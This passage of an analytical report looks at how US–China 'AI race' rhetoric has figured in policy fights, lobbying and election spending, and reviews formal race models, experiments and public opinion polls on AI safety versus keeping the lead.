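Companies that couldn't stop states from making their own AI rules asked Washington for preemption, a national law or order that prevents states from doing so. OpenAI argued for preemption in its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. The group's chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

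In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Abiri writes that supporters warned America would lose the race to China without it. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, even though race language in Washington was about as strong as it had ever been. Many Republicans cared more about the rights of their own states than about the race with China.

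Trump then tried to achieve part of the same aim without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. CSET researchers have analysed the legal and political problems with this approach. An executive order can't cancel a state law on its own, and the threat of a legal challenge didn't stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

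The White House also published a national policy framework for AI in March 2026. But CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that Congress had stalled on AI by that September, and that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards. While Congress is deadlocked, the state laws stay in place, but the country has no national safety legislation.

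### The order postponed in May 2026

The White House postponed an executive order on AI safety in May 2026 and issued it at the start of June. The order asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes this as a major change for an administration that began by revoking Biden's order on AI safety.

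Whatever caused the delay, it lasted only a few weeks. People who use the race argument usually oppose pauses like a 30-day assessment, since Chinese developers would not have to wait. The administration asked for the assessment while still describing AI as a race. In September 2026 Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note. One possible explanation is that the hacking abilities of models such as Claude Mythos Preview had given officials a national security reason to test AI as well as one to build it quickly.

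Race language has had a similarly mixed effect on international talks. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in 2026 and called for cooperation on AI rules, the head of the American Edge Project accused lawmakers like him of falling for Chinese propaganda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. Yet Bessent was leading the American side as the US and Chinese governments considered official talks on AI.

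### Money for elections

AI companies and their investors have also used the race argument in election campaigns. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money independently of candidates). It raised more than $100 million to back pro-AI candidates and oppose policies that it said would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one for California policy and one for state candidates elsewhere.

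Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised a record $239 million. Sam Altman personally gave the same amount. These donors wanted different policies, especially on chips, so their donations didn't all support the same version of the race argument.

When campaign money accompanies the race argument, it is harder to judge the argument's effect. A legislator who votes against a safety bill may fear China or a well-funded opponent at the next election, and in either case China is the more respectable reason to give in public.

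### Did the argument decide the outcomes?

People who used the race argument won some of these disputes and lost others, and there is another possible explanation for almost every result.

| What they wanted | Who used the race argument | Outcome | Another possible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government money for OpenAI, from 2017 | Altman | No sign that OpenAI received it | Officials saw no evidence for the claim |
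| No new antitrust or privacy law, 2021–22 | Technology and business lobby groups | Congress passed neither | Congress fails to pass most bills |
| Tighter chip controls, from 2021 | National security commission, later Anthropic | Government adopted them in 2022 and tightened them twice | Concern about Chinese weapons |
| Looser chip controls, 2025 | Nvidia, David Sacks | H200 sales allowed for a fee | Nvidia's lobbying, revenue, trade talks with China |
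| Defeat of SB 1047, 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Legislature passed it, governor vetoed it | The governor's objections to its design |
| No state AI laws, from 2025 | OpenAI, American Edge Project, White House | Moratorium failed; three states passed safety laws | Support for states' rights |

This list is too small and selective to give a success rate. Researchers who study race rhetoric look for disputes where people used it, and they are more likely to notice the memorable ones. A fairer test would compare similar bills that lobbyists fought with and without the China argument, though companies now use it so widely that bills fought without it might be hard to find.

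The race argument could also affect which policies politicians consider, even if it doesn't decide any single vote. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chips, but both say that America has to win. A politician who listens to both will hear two strategies for beating China, but may never hear the case that there is no race to AGI, or that America should negotiate limits with China. The criticism of Sanders suggests that making that case is politically risky. He made it anyway, and officials in the same administration were considering talks themselves.

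Public statements can show who made the race argument before a decision, but they seldom show whether it changed the decision, and private records are more useful for that. Axios's background interviews are better evidence of what Biden's officials believed than any of their speeches, and the intelligence official's check on Altman's claim is rare evidence that someone heard the argument and rejected it. Similar accounts from Newsom's office or the Commerce Department would reveal more about the argument's influence than another count of how often people use it.

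## What formal models say about talk, rivalry and safety

Formal modelers start from theory instead of public records. They make assumptions about what rival developers want and know, then work out what a rational developer would do.

### The leader's choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of a race to build the first powerful AI, which later researchers have extended. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

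In the model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI. Here e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's safe win compared with its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win.

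Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by D. The leader can work out its choice as follows:

1. To overtake the leader, the rival has to give up enough safety to make up the gap. It can win only with a safety level below s − D.
2. If the rival does this, its expected payoff is just under s − D, the probability that its AI works.
3. If the rival stays out, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e).
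4. The rival therefore stays out when s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the rival out, which is D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. If it were more careful than that, the rival would overtake it.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Chance of disaster | Rival's payoff if it stays out | Rival's payoff if it overtakes |
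| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | Just under 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | Just under 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.05 | Just under 0.05 |

Both teams lose from this. When enmity is 0.8, the leader expects a payoff of 0.25 and the rival 0.05. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and get 1, and the rival would get 0.2. But the rival could then cut its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and expect almost 0.8. The leader knows this, so it takes less than full precautions.

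### Two ways that rhetoric could matter

This model does not include public messaging, so race language could affect safety in it only by changing enmity or the apparent size of the lead. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. If rhetoric raised enmity to 0.8 or made the lead look like 0.1, the safety level would fall to 0.25. Both changes together would cut it to 0.125.

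The model does not show that rhetoric has these effects, so anyone who uses it to argue against race rhetoric is assuming them. The model also implies that rhetoric is sometimes harmless. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader takes full precautions, and a little more hostility does not change that.

Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, meaning how much each would mind the other winning, but their derivation uses only the rival's. The leader wants to win in any case, and how far it cuts precautions depends on how much the rival would mind losing. If America leads, speeches that make Chinese officials dread an American victory matter more in this model than speeches that make Americans dislike China. Amodei's hope that democracies would permanently keep the upper hand could increase that dread, while his offer to share the benefits with cooperating countries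 would reduce it if Chinese officials believed it. Threat inflation could also matter, because an American developer that overestimated how much China would mind losing would cut its precautions needlessly.

Race language doesn't always make the lead look smaller, either. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that America's lead was narrowing, but Trump has insisted that "we are leading China, and all others", in a remark that Rendall and colleagues quote. A developer that believed Trump would have less reason to hurry. (Strictly speaking, mistaken beliefs are outside this version of the model, in which both teams know the true gap.)

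Supporters of the democratic-lead argument could accept the derivation and reply that high enmity is justified, since a world run by an authoritarian government might be nearly as bad as a disaster. They may be right, but the leader's safety level falls just as far when the enmity is justified. The model therefore shows that warnings about China may reduce safety even when they are true, but not whether people should tone them down.

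### Information and danger

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know different amounts. In one case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last, everyone knows everything. For two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
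| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The percentages illustrate the formulas and are not forecasts. Teams are always safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, because a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to think that cutting corners will win the race. At the lower level of enmity here, teams are slightly safer when they know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other.

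When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When teams also know their rival's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the rival is close behind, however capable the two are.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They added a decisiveness parameter, m, which sets how much a small performance advantage improves the chance of winning. A country that is ahead by 0.2 after its precautions have reduced its performance wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20. As m becomes very large, the leader's choice becomes D/e again, so the earlier model is a special case of this one.

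More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a country win. Decisiveness also affects whether sharing information increases risk. In an example with enmity at 0.9, sharing information was riskier than keeping it private only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. Below that, openness mainly let countries discover that they were far apart, so they competed less.

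This suggests another way that race language could reduce safety. People who describe AI as a race with a finish line in effect claim that m is high, while Arbel and Tokson, who deny there is one, in effect claim that m is low. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments probably think a race is more decisive when they expect rapid progress. If so, a forecast that AGI is two years away could encourage corner-cutting even if the forecaster never mentioned China.

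The historical examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they don't test it. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race, because rivals did not know how far it had got. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which turned out to be only four months behind, hurried to catch up.

### When racing is rational

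In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) used a simpler model to ask when a country should race at all. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If the countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the extra risk of catastrophe.

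Accelerating against a careful rival therefore improves a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B), and costs it c. Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, so that the improvement is 2.4. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own pace | Rival's pace | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 2.6 | −0.4 |
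| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 2 |

When c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and each gets 5, although each would have got 6 if both had been careful. When c is 4, they are in a coordination game. Each does best by matching its rival, so the outcome is stable if both are careful or if both accelerate.

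These games roughly correspond to two of the main positions on race language. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country would race whatever anyone told it about its rival's plans. In the coordination game, expectations decide the outcome. With the numbers above, a country should accelerate if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will. A speech that raised its estimate from 30 to 50 percent would start a race that neither side wanted, and the rival's response would seem to confirm the speech. This is the self-fulfilling race that critics describe, and it can happen even when both countries act rationally.

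Talk could also turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, either by raising A − B through claims that the winner will dominate the world, or by lowering c through claims that safety worries are exaggerated. Warnings about catastrophe do the opposite if both governments believe them. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries always agree about the benefits and risks, and they list differing perceptions as a limitation. That limitation is a large one here because rhetoric works by changing perceptions.

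The conclusion that a country should always race against a racing rival also depends on the model's assumption that the damage, c, is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Joining a rival that is already racing therefore adds nothing to c. If a second racer added more than 2.4 to c in the example, a country would do better to stay careful even while its rival raced. Two reckless projects are probably more dangerous than one, so this assumption seriously weakens the case for matching a rival's pace.

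Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, both sides prefer restraint, but each will race if it doubts the other. They reason that superintelligence powerful enough to give a decisive military advantage would also make a race extremely dangerous, through great-power war, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. In the RAND model's terms, a very large A − B comes with a very large c. This is partly persuasive, but for their argument to hold, c must also be the larger of the two effects, and nobody has measured either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also concludes from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

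Restraint is also much harder to sustain when countries believe AGI is imminent, according to a version of the model that Abraham and colleagues extended to many rounds. AGI might or might not arrive in each round, and ordinary AI brings smaller rewards in the meantime. When c is 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, if AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, two countries that each commit to a fixed pace will both stay careful only if the careful pace earns at least 1.4 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 10 percent, an advantage of about 0.16 is enough. Restraint also requires a way to check what the rival is doing, because a country can't respond to cheating it can't detect.

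### Companies without a foreign rival

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms instead of countries. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

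They also found a critical market size below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. A likely reason is that a competitor may cause the same disaster even if a firm holds back.

This result is the best theoretical support for the view that commercial incentives would drive racing without any nationalist language. A large enough prize and competitors who want it are sufficient, even if the firms have no enmity towards a foreign country and no mistaken beliefs about one. But the result concerns only possible incentives. The model doesn't show how large the AI market is compared with the critical size, so it can't show how much of the present haste is commercial.

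### When a hawk can provoke both sides

In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2012) include speech in a formal model of conflict. Two leaders each choose a hawkish or a dovish action, and neither knows how large a downside the other sees in being hawkish. A third party, whom they call an extremist, can only send a public message. They had in mind conflicts such as the one between India and Pakistan, but in AI the hawkish action could be to speed up development.

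A leader's payoffs are:

| Leader's choice | Opponent is hawkish | Opponent is dovish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawkish | −k | a − k |
| Dovish | −v | 0 |

Here k is the leader's own loss from being hawkish, a is the gain from being aggressive towards a dovish opponent, and v is the loss from being dovish when the opponent is aggressive.

If v is larger than a, the actions are strategic complements: hawkishness on one side makes hawkishness more attractive to the other. With v = 6, a = 2 and k = 3, a leader facing a hawk loses 3 by being hawkish and 6 by being dovish, so it chooses to be hawkish. Facing a dove, it prefers to be dovish. If v is smaller than a, the actions are strategic substitutes, and hawkishness on one side makes the other more inclined to back down. With v = 2, a = 6 and k = 3, the leader is dovish when facing a hawk and hawkish when facing a dove.

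Now suppose that a hawkish extremist knows its own leader's costs, and everyone knows that it wants that leader to be hawkish and the opponent dovish. If the actions are complements, the extremist can still provoke both sides. It sends a provocative message only when its own leader is wavering and would otherwise choose peace. The opponent, hearing the message, expects the leader to turn hawkish and so becomes hawkish itself. The leader does turn hawkish, because it foresees this reaction.

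Even when the extremist sends no provocation, the opponent learns from the silence that the leader is not one of the waverers who would have chosen peace, and so becomes somewhat more hawkish than if there were no extremist. Both leaders are worse off with the extremist present, including leaders who are hawks themselves.

If the actions are substitutes, the hawk has no influence. It has no reason to send a message that makes the opponent more aggressive, because its own leader would then back down. A dovish extremist can have influence, for example by holding an event such as a peace rally. Its own leader backs down, but the opponent becomes more aggressive, so the effect on peace is unclear. If the actions are complements, a dove has no influence, because everyone knows it would send the calming message whatever its leader was like.

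Provocation is possible under strategic complements but not inevitable, because there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the extremist. Baliga and Sjöström show that this equilibrium can disappear if the opponent's leader becomes more popular at home by responding aggressively. Something similar could happen in AI policy, since politicians who favour cooperation risk being accused of weakness.

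AI development could be a game of complements or of substitutes. In the RAND model the actions are complements, because a country always gains more by accelerating when its rival accelerates. But a country too far behind to win may give up when the leading country speeds up, as in a game of substitutes. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) found that actions are substitutes if conflict is very damaging or the advantage of moving first is small. So provocation should work best when leaders believe that being first matters a great deal, and race language encourages that belief.

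The model fits AI companies only partly. Like the extremist in the model, an executive who wants public money or lighter regulation wants the home government to hurry, and everyone knows it. But the extremist also knows whether its leader is wavering, so the opponent has to treat its message as evidence of that. The model predicts reactions like the remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai, that the Action Plan was making things harder for supporters of safety guardrails, although that plan came from the government itself. China's push to make its own chips, however, was a response to export controls, not to talk.

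### Does a larger lead buy safety?

Supporters of the democratic-lead argument expect a country with a larger lead to take more precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this expectation up to a point. With enmity at 0.4, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the leader's safety level from 0.25 to 0.5. The leader takes full precautions once the lead reaches 0.4, so a larger lead adds no further safety.

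Some ways of gaining a lead also increase enmity. If export controls raised America's lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.375. In this model, a policy improves safety only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases the rival's enmity. Supporters of the controls have focused on the size of the lead, and there is no good measure of enmity.

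*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lead can itself be dangerous. In its model, countries learn over time, and at each stage a country can deploy a risky technology or wait to understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the lagging country is weak, that country uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so a clear lead is safer than a close race. If enmity is high and the lagging country is fairly capable, it gambles on the risky technology because it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, catching up reduces the danger to both countries.

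The models differ because they make different assumptions about what the trailing country can do. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader cuts its precautions just enough to keep out the trailing country, which never causes the disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the trailing country may act first and cause the disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar tendency among participants in a laboratory game.

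China seems closer to the dangerous case than to the safe one. Its companies are only months behind, so it is a capable competitor, and relations between the US and Chinese governments are poor. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which might make China too weak to gamble or might give it more reason to gamble. Both outcomes are possible in the model, but nobody knows how long a lead marks the line between them.

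Using the lead for safety research might also achieve less than its supporters expect. Stafford and his co-authors found that making the riskiest technologies safer can tempt countries that are not yet using them to start, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Safety research can still help, but a leader also has to resist deploying riskier systems as its precautions improve.

All these results treat the leading country as a single decision-maker, but American developers also race one another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent when enmity is 1, capabilities are between 0 and 1 and everyone is fully informed. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation helps in some circumstances. A merger would remove the competitive pressure between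 the companies involved, but *Racing to the Precipice* does not account for any harm from giving one organisation that much power.

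## Experiments and opinion surveys

Unlike formal models, experiments and surveys record what real people do and think, but the participants are usually members of the public rather than executives or ministers. Very few of these studies have varied the use of race language.

### A race game played for money

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an online experiment in which each participant played a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5.

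Unsafe choices also earned more points immediately. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose the unsafe option, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

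Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

For a game of nine rounds, which is the expected length, these rules give the following average earnings in points:

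| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always makes safe choices, so taking some risk is advantageous even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

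Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held, and players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants across all three groups.

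The findings in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis, done after the predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the simpler regressions, the odds were more than twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. The link was weaker in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, where it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also warn that the regressions can't show that one choice caused the next, because the same earlier rounds influence both players' choices.

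The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048 and 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

The game's rules could explain part of the effect of falling behind. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and earn more in each round without risk. An AI company that is behind has no such protection, and an accident it caused could also harm everyone else, which the game did not model.

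This experiment varied the risk but gave all players the same description of a race for supremacy between two companies. The description did not mention countries. To test race framing directly, an experiment could keep the same rules and tell half the players that they were working on parallel research projects.

The game is still relevant to race language because it suggests that people cut corners when they see a rival doing so. The players saw each other's choices on the screen, whereas a chief executive often has to rely on rumours and speeches, so claims about a rival could matter more outside the laboratory, but that is a guess. The participants were also very different from people who run AI companies. Their average age was 28, 44 percent were South African, and they were playing for a few pounds. Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, whose leader, Max Tegmark, opposes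 racing to superintelligence. The paper does state plainly that its original predictions failed.

### An experiment that changed the message

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an experiment that did vary what people read about the race. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for them in June 2018. All the participants first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which America and China were investing billions of dollars. A control group of about 500 read nothing more, and the others read one of three additions in the style of a news article:

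- The nationalist message argued that America should invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a National Security Council official about "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The war-risk message warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not fully understand. It quoted Elon Musk's warning that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
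- The common-humanity message gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Participants then gave their opinion of two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The shares who agreed were:

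| Message | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (control group) | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| War risk | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

The nationalist message had no detectable effect on either answer. The war-risk message reduced support for military investment by 27 percent, according to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the study's China chapter, published by the Center for the Governance of AI. That figure, which seems large beside a fall from 49 to 46 percent, probably refers to people's average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The published responses, excluding "don't know", average about 0.6 in the control group and 0.4 after the war-risk message, and a small change is a large percentage of a number so close to zero. In their summary, Zhang and Dafoe call the effect slight.

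This result is only weak evidence against the claim that nationalist race talk makes people want to race. Every group read about an arms race, and the experiment compared that framing alone with the same framing plus a nationalist argument, so it can't show what the race framing did by itself. The groups were also so small that a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily have been chance. And the participants read a few sentences once, four years before ChatGPT, while Americans have now heard politicians and executives talk about the race for years.

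The war-risk result is not strong evidence either, because three messages and two statements give six comparisons, and one of six can look significant by chance. If the result is real, it suggests that describing the dangers of a race can reduce support for racing, even among people who have just read that the race has begun.

### Later experiments and Chinese respondents

A newer and much larger experiment tested policies instead of messages. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features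 at random to measure how much each one affected people's choices.

Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Respondents in the five countries other than China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, preferred international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's competitive position. That is plausible, but the experiment did not mention a rival, and China and the United States differ from the other five countries in many other ways.

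The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, describes a survey in which students in China were optimistic about AI and strongly supported regulating it. They also tended to think that safe AI requires cooperation between China and the United States. These results don't fit the idea that Chinese people will see any talk of safety as an American trick, though students don't set Chinese policy.

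Lundgren and Tallberg compared elite respondents, whom they defined as people with a good education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. Both groups preferred safety to innovation, but the elite group did so less strongly. If this preference is weaker still among people with more power, ministers and chief executives may care less about safety than the public does. The study has no closer evidence on such decision-makers, though, and well-paid professionals are a poor proxy for them.

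No published study appears to show that race language changed a decision by an executive or a minister. This doesn't rule out an effect, because senior people rarely take part in experiments. They might be harder to persuade than the public because they have better information about rivals, or easier to persuade because they have far more to lose if a rival wins. Researchers could test this by giving officials in a simulated crisis identical intelligence about a Chinese AI project, describing the situation as a race to only half of them, and recording how much safety testing each group ordered before deployment.

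### How much Americans care about leading

Polls have found that most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but the share who feel strongly about it depends on the answer choices. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 adults how important it was for America to be the world leader in AI "development and use", from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent answered 10, and 72 percent answered 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win contest was "a resounding yes".

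Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults almost the same question in June, but with answers in words. Only 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for America to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important.

The two surveys' results are probably closer than they look, though opinion may have cooled in the year between them. Pew's top three answers add up to 77 percent, not far from RAND's 72 percent, and someone who answers 6 out of 10 could easily choose "somewhat important" from Pew's list. Americans' support for leading in AI is therefore broad, but "resounding" exaggerates how strongly many of them feel.

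Neither question mentioned a trade-off, so people could call national leadership critical without deciding whether they would accept less safety testing, higher electricity bills or a greater risk of war to get it. Asking about several priorities at once better shows where leadership ranks. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) asked 2,140 adults about several in September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. (AP-NORC's own summary calls this item competition with "other countries", which some people may understand differently.) In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too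 slowly.

In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners considered American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent on the Democratic side. Trump's speeches about winning the race may have persuaded his supporters, but people who already wanted to beat China may also have been more likely to support him, and a single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

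In Pew's survey, Americans were also more likely to think China was ahead in developing AI (36 percent) than America (12 percent), and the rest thought they were equal or weren't sure. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which most respondents put China ahead in AI capability but trusted it less than America. Yet even Anthropic, which has warned repeatedly about China, estimated in 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead.

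This mistaken belief is older than most of the race talk, so threat inflation may not explain it. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked half their participants to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research. Forty-six percent rated America's as above average or the best in the world, and 53 percent rated China's that highly. RAND's survey suggests that general attitudes to China matter more than knowledge of AI. People who were more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China taking the lead.

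### When leadership and safety conflict

A few pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety rules and staying ahead of China. Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even with that warning. The article gives no percentages for the question, so the size of the majority is unclear. TIME reported an earlier poll in which a large majority of voters also doubted that America should race ahead without domestic regulation to compete with China.

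Change Research had asked a similar question in March 2025, when a majority of 2,299 voters preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. A majority in the same survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China down, so at least some voters must have held both views, which are consistent with each other. Zhang and Dafoe had found something similar in 2018, when people's views on military investment were almost uncorrelated with their views on cooperating with China (−0.05), so many people apparently didn't see the two as alternatives until they were asked to choose.

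The preference for safety looks less secure in another poll. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

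The wording may explain much of the difference between the Politico and Change Research results. "Stricter rules" suggests tests and penalties, which voters may doubt would end America's lead, while "slowing down" makes the risk to that lead explicit. If so, warnings about China affect support for a pause more than support for regulation.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters that June, found the strongest support for regulation. Asked to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78 percent chose the standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. Only 16 percent wanted to stop states from regulating AI. The institute describes its research as independent, but its report argues for binding oversight, and the wording of its main question favours that position. One option said the standards would prevent AI from creating bioweapons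 or escaping human control, while the other made users responsible for any illegal activity. The report lists losing ground to China among the arguments against regulation, but none of the choices it describes presents that as a consequence of safety rules. The participants also came from opt-in online panels, whereas AP-NORC drew its sample at random.

| Survey | Question | Result | Did people have to choose between safety and the lead? |
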